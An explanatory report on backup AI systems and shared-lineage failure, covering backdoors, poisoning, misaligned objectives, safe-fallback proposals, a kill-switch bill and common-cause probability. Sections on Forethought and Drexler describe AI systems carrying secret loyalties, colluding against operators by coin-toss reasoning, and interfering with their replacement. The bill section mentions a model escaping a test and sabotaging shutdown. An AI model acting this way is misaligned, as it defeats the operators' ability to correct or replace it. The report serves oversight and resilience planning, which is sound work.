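# Independent, isolated backups of AI systems against the failure of a single model lineage

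## What a model lineage is and how one can fail

An independent, isolated backup of an AI system is a second means of doing the system's work, built separately from the first and kept apart from it. Operators can turn to it if they lose the main system or stop trusting it. Engineers have long kept such backups, but many AI products descend from the same trained model, and a fault in that model can reach all of them. Whether a backup helps therefore depends on where it came from, and judging this takes some knowledge of how developers make a model.

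### From training run to service

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Few developers publish the whole process that produced their weights. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family, releasing the data, code and intermediate states of every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

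The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights until they predict text well, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments). Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and a short further stage extends the model to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. The Olmo team trained the base first to imitate worked answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that passed a check. The team made three kinds of model from one base: Think, which reasons at length before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, a research variant. Training the larger version of Think, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, roughly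 47 for the base and 9 for post-training.

With costs split like that, the obvious way to save money is to reuse somebody else's base model. A developer can fine-tune it (train the finished weights further on narrower data), quantize it (store the weights at lower precision), attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or merge it with another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. One base model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by outside developers.

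Most users send requests to a service rather than handling weights themselves. The service combines the weights with a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), server software, instructions and filters. Any of these added parts can go wrong on its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights, and that a model repository can contain code that runs when the model is loaded.

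### Lineages, product names and shared ancestry

A lineage is a base model together with every model derived from its weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also defines a derived model by its inherited weights, and excludes models that share only architecture or code. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, describe a lineage as a tree with the base model at its root. Since each child starts from its parent's weights, vulnerabilities pass from parent to child and never the other way. They cite earlier work in which adversarial prompts (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) tuned on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models. A model merged from two lineages belongs to both and can inherit faults from either.

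Many vulnerable models did not appear to inherit their vulnerabilities from a parent model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that 136 of them were the base for 419 other models. But of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent.

Product names don't reliably show whether two models share a lineage. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, on code, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Someone who kept Kimi K2.5 as a backup for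 Composer 2 would have had products from two companies in two countries, but both from the same lineage. A single company may also openly offer the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5, but with some safeguards lifted.

Models with nearly the same name can also belong to different lineages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began with those of Meta's Llama. Both were then trained on the outputs of the same teacher model, DeepSeek's R1. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one is called distillation.

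Two lineages with separate weights can still have shared ancestry, meaning common data, code, model outputs, tools or people. In the well-documented case of Olmo 3, the base model was not built from Qwen's weights, but the Olmo team used answers from Qwen 3 32B as the preferred examples in part of Think's post-training. They also used the same Qwen model to grade open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. This is a competitor's allegation, but if it is true, a customer who moves from Claude to one of Moonshot's Kimi models may be moving to a separate lineage trained partly on Claude's outputs.

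How much shared ancestry matters depends on the trait. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced a harmless one, the habit of writing "wait" before correcting a step. Thirteen of 14 models picked it up when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning transcripts, although their base models lacked it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) detected the mark of R1 in two distilled Qwen models and in all twelve later descendants it tested. But *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that distillation had no measurable effect on a geometric pattern in how small models represent true statements. Two models that had never had a teacher showed the pattern more strongly than two Llama models that had. This is only partly reassuring for anyone planning a backup, because models with no known teacher in common still came to resemble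 one another.

Checking a model's descent from outside is hard. Hugging Face lets developers declare a base model, but the declaration is optional and nobody verifies it. Ogawa and colleagues' method identified the right parent 74% of the time in small test families of seven or nine models, compared with 17% or less by chance. It requires the probabilities that a model assigns to given text and a list of the fine-tuning tasks. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares weights directly, and on benchmarks of small models its score separated true descendants from distilled and independent models without error. Customers of a closed service can't see the weights, so they mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them.

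### How a lineage fails

A single-lineage failure is an event that makes all models of one lineage unusable or untrustworthy at once. Five kinds matter here.

The simplest failure is loss of the weights, through hardware failure, mistaken deletion or sabotage. A model can also be withdrawn, when the weights still exist but the developer retires it or a government orders it off the market. An ordinary defect is an unintended flaw in the model's behaviour, and it ships with the product if nobody notices it in time. Cursor found small defects while training Composer 2, when the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or to use no tool except the terminal, and the company added rewards to correct them.

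Poisoning means deliberately planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. It can produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a request. The last kind is a misaligned objective, where training itself leaves a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended, possibly while it performs well on their tests.

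In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) class accidental failures as safety problems and intentional attacks as security problems, and add that the consequences often overlap. The distinction matters for backups because, while an accident in the main system happens whether or not there is a spare, an attacker who knows about the spare can go after both.

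Failures also differ in how soon people notice them. When weights vanish or a service closes, work stops and everyone notices, but a backdoor leaves the service running as before. The time between a compromise and its discovery, called the dwell time, determines which restore points (stored states that operators can return to) are still clean. If a backdoor went unnoticed for eight months, every state stored during that time is suspect.

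Theft of a model's weights is a serious security failure, since the thief can run the model and tune adversarial prompts against its whole family. But it does not count as a lineage failure, because the owner still has the model and has lost no capability. Backups would need to address it only if the owner responded by switching the model off.

### What can take its place

A fallback is whatever takes over when the main system stops. It can be a backup copy, which is a stored duplicate of the weights, or an earlier version, which is an older model of the same lineage kept so that users can return to it. It can also be an independent version, which is a model of another lineage that can do the same work. Other fallbacks are simpler software, such as fixed rules, a search index or the program the model replaced, and people. Tegan Maharaj, a researcher with a background in ecological risk, said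 in her talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* that "we should always have a working human backup", because without backups the economic pressure against using an off switch is too strong.

Any of these backups also needs to be isolated from the main system's networks, credentials, updates and staff. Without isolation, a single cause can disable both the main system and the backup meant to protect it, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a stolen administrator password is enough if it opens both stores of weights.

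Engineers also sort spares by readiness. ReliaSoft's *Determining the Reliability of a System with Standby Redundancy* defines standby redundancy as an arrangement in which the spare carries no load until the active unit fails. In cold standby, as QNX's *Cold, warm, and hot standby* describes it, operators have to notice the failure, load the replacement from storage, initialize it and bring it into service. For an AI model, a cold spare is a set of weights on a disk, a warm spare has its weights already loaded onto idle processors, and a hot spare is a second model running and ready to take requests immediately.

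Keeping a backup ready to run costs money and makes it harder to isolate. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so at one byte each a warm standby of that size takes up about a terabyte of processor memory that sits unused on most days. A hot standby that receives the same updates and requests as the main model is open to the same attacks, while a disk in a vault needs no network connection. Cold storage is still exposed to a hazard that arc42, a catalogue of software qualities, lists for standby in general: an untested switchover runs for the first time in a real outage and silently fails. The catalogue's remedy is to stop the active system on purpose, on a schedule, and time the recovery.

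### Which backup survives which failure

The table below assumes that the backup is isolated and tested. Its entries are deductions from how models are made, not measurements, and the column for independent versions is the least certain.

| Failure | Backup copy | Earlier version | Independent version | Simpler software | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights lost or deleted | Survives | Survives, with less capability | Survives | Survives, for the tasks it covers | Survive, at lower speed and volume |
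| Withdrawal by developer or government | Only if the operator holds the weights and may still run them | Only if the withdrawal spares it | Survives, unless the same order covers it | Survives | Survive |
| Ordinary defect | Fails if the defect is in the weights | Only if it predates the defect | Survives, unless it has the same defect | Survives | Survive |
| Poisoning or backdoor | Fails | Only if it predates the poisoning | Survives, unless the poison reached it through shared ancestry | Survives, unless the compromised model wrote it | Survive |
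| Misaligned objective | Fails | Only if it predates the objective | Survives, unless similar training produced a similar objective | Survives, unless the misaligned model wrote it | Survive |

If an operator loses a model's weights to a deletion, restoring a backup copy brings back the same model. But if the weights contain a backdoor, the copy contains the same backdoor with the same trigger, and restoring it also restores the attacker's access. Making more copies or guarding them better does not remove the backdoor.

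An earlier version can escape the fault, but only if it predates the fault, and the product's release date is not enough to establish that. Cursor's Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026, and handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that it starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2. Going back from 2.5 to 2 would therefore undo a fault that Cursor introduced between the two versions, but not a fault in the Kimi weights.

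Going back further soon loses much of the model's capability. If someone had poisoned the midtraining data of the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, the last clean state would be the one at the end of pretraining. Kou and colleagues tested the model at each stage on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It solved 0.1% after pretraining, 35.7% after midtraining and 91.0% as the finished Think model. The clean state would therefore be useless as a fallback, but a developer who had found and removed the poison could restart from it and repeat only the later stages, which took about twelve of the 56 days on the 32B model's schedule. It is doubtful that even this would work for a misaligned objective, because there may be no identifiable day on which it began.

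### Standby and voting

This report is about standby redundancy, in which one system does the work and another replaces it when it fails. Engineers also use redundancy by running several systems at once and comparing their outputs. Inst Tools, a site for instrumentation engineers, describes industrial controllers of both kinds. Some have a spare processor that takes over when the main one fails, and others pass their processors' outputs through a two-out-of-three voter. arc42 distinguishes the two approaches by their goals, with voting used to mask a wrong output and standby used to keep a service available after a crash.

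Voting runs every model on every request, so it can catch a bad answer that nobody suspected, but only while most of the models are sound. If two of the three models come from one lineage and carry the same backdoor, they outvote the third. Standby needs only one working model at a time, but it doesn't compare answers, so a monitor or a person has to notice that something is wrong and order the switch. A deleted model is easy to notice, but if the running model has a backdoor, the standby goes unused until the backdoor is detected.

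## Who has proposed backup AI systems, and why

People have proposed backup AI systems for different reasons. Some worry that an enemy will learn a model's weaknesses, and others that a model will turn against its owners. Another worry is that once hospitals and banks rely on a model, switching it off will itself do damage. Each worry leads to a different kind of backup, and the proposals differ on what would make a backup independent.

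### One model in every weapon

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, considered what happens when armed forces adapt civilian models. One of their examples is an image recognizer trained to spot vehicles for a self-driving car, which a military developer retrains to spot aircraft. This retraining, called transfer learning, changes only a small part of the network. An enemy can therefore download the public original, look for images that fool it, and try them on the military version, perhaps without the owner ever finding out.

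The paper also points out that few companies build models of equal quality for the same task. Often one model is best, so everybody uses it and it becomes "a predictable single point of failure". (That was truer in 2019 than it is now, when several companies sell general models of similar ability.) The paper proposes building several different models for each task, using them redundantly, and continuing to modify or rebuild them. An enemy who captures one weapon then learns the weaknesses of only one model, which may already be out of date.

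Feldman and colleagues suggest creating variety with an evolutionary program, which generates many network designs and keeps the ones that work. Such a program can produce several networks with different structures for the same problem. They also think models built from scratch in secure facilities could be much harder to exploit, though more expensive.

The plan's obvious weakness is its expense. According to the paper, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, took about 40 days to train. An army that followed the advice would pay for several training runs per task, and again at each rebuild. Feldman and colleagues doubt that companies or universities will do this, because both reward raw performance rather than the ability to survive an attack.

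The plan also doesn't specify how different the systems must be. Two networks with different structures still have shared ancestry if they learned from the same pictures, and the paper offers no test of whether an image that fools one would fool the other. It also doesn't explain how anyone would know when to switch, although it raises the concern that the exploitation would be undetectable.

People make a poor fallback for autonomous weapons because nobody can take over a fight that runs at machine speed. Feldman and colleagues expect the success of these weapons to push human operators out of the loop, first into supervision and finally into the role of a "killswitch operator" who watches a weapon that is always on. Maharaj's advice to keep a working human backup assumes that people can still do the job when the machine stops.

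### Several developers instead of one

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed a Plan B of defensive AI systems strong enough to oppose a rogue AI. He uses the term "rogue AI" for a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. He thinks regulation would lower the chance of a rogue AI but could not rule one out, because some countries will have weak rules and some developers will ignore the rules.

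Under one proposal, a group of democracies would pay for several laboratories to build backup AI systems. The labs would be nonprofits, independent of companies and of any single government. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their computing power. The labs would share their progress with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders, so that nobody could design an attack around those methods.

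His argument depends on this sharing. If one lab produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, while far ahead of the others, that AI would be the most powerful system on the planet. But if the labs had kept one another up to date, the rogue would face "several good AIs of at least equal capability". Sharing would also help if one of the democracies collapsed, since the others would still have comparable systems.

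But what keeps the labs' models similarly capable also makes them alike in other ways. Even if the labs exchange no weights, their models will have shared ancestry, and a training method that gave one model a harmful goal may have done the same to the others. The defending models would then be as strong as the rogue but might have the same fault. Common safety standards carry a similar risk, because the other labs' tests would probably also miss a flaw that one lab's tests missed. Bengio himself writes that nobody yet knows how to build a system that is guaranteed to be safe, so he assumes a lot when he uses the word "good".

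The labs could reduce the problem by sharing selectively. A lab can learn what to avoid from a warning about another lab's failure without adding anything to its model, whereas training on shared data or model outputs directly shapes the model's weights. Bengio doesn't make this distinction and lists safety methods, capability advances and countermeasures together as things to share. But if labs withheld their capability advances, their AIs would become less equal in capability, and no other lab's AI could match a rogue AI from the strongest lab.

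His defenders also differ from ordinary standbys because they run at the same time as the rogue AI and oppose it. The scheme does not provide for them to take over a failed model's work, so it might protect a country from a rogue AI and still leave its hospitals without software.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, which could give them some of the protection of an independent backup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. One way to do this is through a secret loyalty, a hidden objective that makes a model serve its maker while it appears to serve everyone.

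A secret loyalty could spread with little human help. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, until loyal systems reach the armed forces. The successors might have entirely new weights, in which case the hidden objective would have passed from one lineage to another through the tools used to build the new one, and a buyer who checked only for inherited weights would miss it.

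If a government relied on a single AI supplier, a secret loyalty or a security hole in that supplier's models would affect all its systems at once, including the military ones. Several suppliers of similar ability could have their models monitor one another, and no one supplier would control enough weapons to stage a coup. Forethought recognizes that having several suppliers is not enough, because three arms makers might all use AI from the same project to design their robots, and that project could then subvert all three. It therefore recommends using different AI projects both to design autonomous weapons and to pilot them. None of the other proposals covers the supply chain that far back.

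Another of Forethought's recommendations is in tension with this. If a country puts its AI development into a single project, the report suggests letting several organizations sell access to the resulting models. That would spread control over who can use them, which is the report's main concern. But every seller would be offering the same lineage, so a ministry that signed with three of them would still have a single point of failure.

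Forethought concedes that a single project could reduce racing between developers and might protect its weights better from theft. Having several projects helps only while their models are close in ability, since a much weaker model can neither check a stronger one nor do its work. Forethought's analysis is based on argument and scenarios, and it concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts. The advice could still be used today in principle, but a ministry would have to find out which models helped to write each supplier's code and training data. Suppliers rarely publish this, and Cursor did not even tell customers at launch which base model they were using.

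### Whether separate systems would work together

Bengio and Forethought both rely on one AI system to oppose or expose another, which fails if the systems cooperate. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that designers can prevent such cooperation. He reuses an analysis, from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, of AI systems that answer questions and might lie. Some systems propose answers and others look for mistakes in them. A deception succeeds only if every critic that could expose it keeps quiet. Drexler lists six conditions that favour such a conspiracy and six that hinder it.

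| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Defectors | The plan works even if some systems refuse to join | A single refusal ruins the plan |
| Similarity | The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
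| Repetition | The systems decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | All of them know how things stand | They lack common knowledge of their situation |

He thinks designers can adopt the right-hand column with little extra effort, because they have other reasons to want most of it. For instance, critics that differ from one another catch more mistakes, and a model that stays fixed and remembers nothing between problems gives more stable results.

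Drexler had working teams of models in mind, so his list has to be adapted for backups. A main system with one spare does badly on the number of systems. It does well on communication and repetition if the spare is switched off, because the spare receives no messages and sees nothing until operators start it. But if the main system has a hidden objective, a copy of it already shares that objective and doesn't need to communicate. Similar history, which is much the same as shared ancestry, is probably the most important item on the list for a backup.

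Sceptics reply that this underestimates the systems. If twenty AI systems are far cleverer than the people who set them against one another, and all twenty would do better by cooperating, it would be rash to assume that they can't. They might not even have to exchange messages, since each could work out how the others are likely to reason and cooperate if it expected the same in return. People can't predict the AI systems nearly so well, so they would be left out.

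The systems would not need similar goals to gain from colluding against their operators. Suppose two of them each value controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they let their operators switch them both off, each gets 0. If they push the operators aside and toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5. They would gain nothing if their goals were exactly opposed, because each would then value the other's victory at −1 and the coin toss would be worth 0. But nobody knows how to train two models to have exactly opposite goals.

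The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught. A system that offers such a deal to an honest one may be retired, so if it can't tell which of the others are honest, it has a reason to say nothing. Several of Drexler's conditions are meant to keep it from knowing. He also claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't would not refute him. Adding more systems is perhaps the least convincing of his conditions, since rulers who fear a coup often keep their inner circle small to make it harder for a rebel to find allies.

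Neither side can cite a test on systems as capable as the ones they are arguing about. Most backups don't depend on the answer, because they guard against deleted weights, withdrawn services and ordinary defects, none of which involve scheming by the model. The dispute matters when the main system has a misaligned objective and is capable enough to act on it, because the operators would then be handing its work to a backup model that might help the misaligned one.

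### Switching to a weaker model

The proposal closest to standby redundancy is called safe fallback. Regulators would require developers to prepare and test a replacement for an AI model in advance, just as hospitals have to keep a backup power supply. The replacement would usually be an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust, though it could also be software without any AI. The proposal addresses a problem with the common suggestion that someone could simply unplug a dangerous AI. If the same model screens card payments, adjusts medication in hospitals and coordinates food deliveries, unplugging it could cause millions of dollars in losses or even deaths, so whoever has the power to do it will hesitate.

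The case for regulation is that a developer, left to itself, has too little reason to build a fallback or to use it. The developer earns money while its model keeps running, but society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Four kinds of event could trigger the switch:

- Models on the developer's own servers coordinate to take control or to copy themselves elsewhere.
- A backdoor, or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), spreads widely and causes major failures.
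- An ordinary bug badly damages a model's performance.
- Attackers use the model in a way that the developer can't stop by blocking particular accounts, for instance by having a weaker AI program elsewhere send it requests for help.

In the standard example, which predates GPT-5, a company uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's API to watch its network for intruders. OpenAI then receives credible reports that instances of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack. It notifies the customers that use the model for cyberdefence and immediately reroutes their requests to GPT-4, reformatting the prompts to suit the older model. OpenAI also makes its jailbreak detector more sensitive, and the company puts human security experts on call to back up GPT-4. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may reroute other kinds of work too. GPT-5 returns to service once engineers have stopped the attack, analysed it and fixed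 the cause. OpenAI and the company have planned and tested all these steps beforehand.

Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-4 is a good plan for an ordinary bug, but it is less convincing for the example's danger of colluding models. GPT-4 would not have a fault that first arose in the training of GPT-5, but both models may share an older fault that came from the company's people, code or data. They also use the same interface. If the colluding models had already reached OpenAI's own systems, they might be able to interfere with their replacement or with the mechanism that makes the switch.

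Safe fallback leaves such problems, and most of its design, open. The open questions include whether the fallback needs an air gap, meaning that no network connects it to the main system, and whether the jailbreak that made the switch necessary would also work on the weaker model. Another is whether developers could build the fallback in secret, so that a misaligned model can't learn how the switch works and plan around it. But customers need to know how their prompts and software behave with the fallback, and secrecy would make it hard for them to test this beforehand.

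Some services can't be interrupted long enough to rely on a very isolated backup. A self-driving car can't wait even a few seconds, so it needs a warm or hot spare, whereas a student can do without an AI tutor for a day. Someone would have to decide how long each service can be interrupted and who gets the spare processors first.

Fallbacks also become less useful with age. If potentially misaligned models have been in use for five years, the last version that anyone can vouch for may be several generations old, and returning to it would mean losing most of what users depend on. The scheme also assumes that the dangerous model runs on servers under human control. A model that has copied itself elsewhere, or whose weights anyone can download, would keep running. A fallback might still help a little if that model was using stronger ones, because people could rely on the fallback while the stronger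 models were switched off.

### What the laws ask for

Lawmakers have taken up parts of this idea. Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or help to manage migration. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

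The article requires resilience, but a provider could comply without a backup, because redundancy is only one way to achieve resilience and a backup is only one form of redundancy. A provider that chose a backup could use a second copy of the same weights, because the article sets no condition on where a backup comes from. The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, *The National Law Review* reported.

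The firm that has to comply may also be unable to tell which base model a backup came from. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a checklist for hiring software. Their example uses general-purpose models from other companies to read applications, score candidates and draw up a shortlist. If one model did all three jobs, its failure would stop most of the process. The Act makes the firm that builds the hiring system responsible for the high-risk duties, even though another company made the model. The firm needs technical information that the model's maker may keep secret, so it could buy a second model as a backup without knowing that both came from the same base.

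US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office described the bill as a response to an OpenAI model's escape from a test and the government's shutdown of two Anthropic models. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

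The 13 July draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu published mentions backups only once. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to *consider* requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of responses matched to the danger. These start with slowing the model down and go on to disabling a capability, suspending the model, shutting it down and, last, moving an operation that depends on the model to "a backup system or an earlier version of such technology".

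"Deployment corrections" is also the title of a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams on how developers should respond to incidents with frontier models. The bill's backup clause has little force, because the Secretary could consider it, leave it out of the rules and still comply with the law. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* accordingly reports only that developers "could" have to move services to a backup.

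Emergency orders have the same gap. If the Secretary found that a serious incident had occurred, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing ten deaths, the department could order the company to take proportionate action. That action "may include" any of the four required abilities, and moving to a backup is not one of them. The department could probably order it anyway, because the wording is "include", but a company that had never been required to prepare a backup could hardly produce one in time.

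Customers without a backup would quickly feel the effects of an order. A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force throughout, so a hospital that used the model could wait a week for the result of a first appeal. The bill would not require the hospital to keep a backup, because the hospital doesn't sell access to the model. The developer can't easily provide one either, since switching models often means changing the customer's software as well. The company would have to preserve the model's weights as evidence after an order, but they would be useless as a backup because they are the weights under suspicion.

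The bill defines neither "backup system" nor "earlier version", and it does not require the backup to come from a different lineage. A developer could offer last month's release, or a second product built on the same base model. Yet the incidents that would justify an order include a model pursuing a goal that nobody intended and a model hiding its actions from monitors. In those cases, operators would have the least reason to trust a replacement closely related to the failed model.

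Some critics doubt that the bill would help at all. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the official minimum. Thierer was discussing the whole bill, but his second point applies especially to backups. If an older version from the same lineage satisfied the rules, few companies would pay for a backup from a separate lineage.

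Supporters answer that companies that can stop their AI systems will find it easier to sell them for important work. That argument would be stronger if customers' work could continue after a system was stopped. The sponsors' announcement describes slowing, suspending and shutting down AI systems but doesn't mention backups.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If the House and Senate don't pass it by then, it lapses and has to be reintroduced. Broadband Breakfast also questioned whether the bill would cover the OpenAI incident that prompted it, because the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. A week later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on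 preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described a mandatory kill switch as one of several ideas in Congress, with no clear consensus on which of them could become law.

### What each proposal means by independent

The last column below shows how far these ideas differ by applying each to one case, Cursor's Composer 2 with its base model, Kimi K2.5, as the backup. None of the proposals discusses this case, so the entries are deductions from what each one requires.

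| Proposal | What has to be different | Would Kimi K2.5 count as a backup for Composer 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | The models themselves, through separate design and regular rebuilding | No, because an adapted model keeps the weaknesses of its base |
| Bengio | The organizations, which must not answer to one authority | On that criterion alone, yes |
| Forethought | The suppliers and the AI projects behind them | No, because both products depend on Moonshot's project |
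| Drexler | Histories, objectives and access to information | Doubtful, because the two models share most of their history |
| Safe fallback | The level of trust, usually because the fallback is weaker or older | Yes, if the user had reason to trust Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Nothing specified | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing specified | Yes, as a "backup system" |

Only two of the seven proposals would clearly rule out a backup that has the same base model as the system it replaces, and neither gives the buyer a way to discover the shared base model if the seller doesn't disclose it. The two legal texts, the only proposals that could compel a company to do anything, would allow such a backup.

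## The probability that a backup fails too

The proposals for backup AI use "independent" to mean a different owner, supplier, design or level of trust. In probability theory, two systems fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. With real pairs of systems, it usually raises that chance, and the size of the increase largely determines how useful a backup is.

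Let q be the probability that a system is unusable or untrustworthy when someone needs it. If the main system and its backup each have q = 0.02 and fail independently, both fail with probability q × q = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 occasions. Without a backup, users would have no system they could rely on once in 50 occasions. The value of 0.02 is illustrative, as are the other inputs in the worked examples below, because nobody has measured these quantities for frontier models.

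Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that operators notice each failure and switch to the backup. If they missed one failure in twenty, missed failures alone would leave users on a faulty system with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, more than double the 0.0004 probability that both systems fail. Operators would probably miss a far larger share of backdoors.

### Failures with a shared cause

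Engineers usually allow for dependence with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other units. Two things can then disable both systems:

- The shared cause strikes, with probability βq.
- Each system happens to fail for reasons of its own. One system does so with probability (1−β)q, so both do with probability ((1−β)q)².

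The probability of joint failure is therefore about βq + ((1−β)q)², which is approximate because the shared cause and a coincidence of separate failures can occasionally happen together. With q = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.002 and coincidence contributes 0.000324. The total is about 0.0023, nearly six times the probability if failures were independent. When the main system has failed, the backup has also failed in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2% under independence.

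In this example, shared causes account for one failure in ten but most of the joint failures. Adding a third system barely helps, because in this model a shared cause always disables every unit. The chance of three separate failures coinciding is about 0.000006, but the chance of a shared-cause failure stays at 0.002.

Making each system more reliable may not help much either. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, questions whether β stays constant as components improve, since the extra effort might remove only their independent failures. If developers halved q to 0.01 but left the shared part at 0.002, β would double to 0.2 and the probability of joint failure would fall only from 0.0023 to 0.0021.

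For hardware, Littlewood cites earlier work that had some data for β values between 0.07 and 0.4. At q = 0.02, this range gives a joint failure probability of 0.0017 to 0.0081. Engineers who lack data estimate β with checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, has 37 questions and gives a β of 0.005 to 0.05 for a safety system's processors and 0.01 to 0.10 for its sensors and actuating parts, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen find its scores somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, gives a β of about 0.001 to 0.30. Its weights, which experts chose by judgement, count operating procedures nearly twice as much as similarity in design.

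These numbers can't be applied directly to AI models, where similarity probably matters much more. Between a model and its backup copy, β is 1 for a fault in the weights but could be close to 0 for a broken disk. A single β for "AI failure" would average over causes that have little in common.

Rausand and Lundteigen's distinction between root causes and coupling factors is more useful for AI. A root cause is the basic reason for a failure, and a coupling factor is a common property that exposes several units to it, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. For two lineages, a poisoned web page would be a root cause, and training data that includes the page would be a coupling factor. A developer who filters out the page protects one model, but training the backup on different data keeps the page from affecting both, even if nobody finds it.

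The same slides give a formula for two units whose failures can go unnoticed until the next test. If λ is the rate of such hidden failures and τ is the time between tests, the average probability that both units are down is about ((1−β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2. Testing twice as often cuts the first term, for independent failures that coincide, to a quarter, but cuts the second, for shared failures, only to a half. The formula assumes that tests detect every failure. A monthly test of a stored model would reveal a corrupted file but miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include the trigger.

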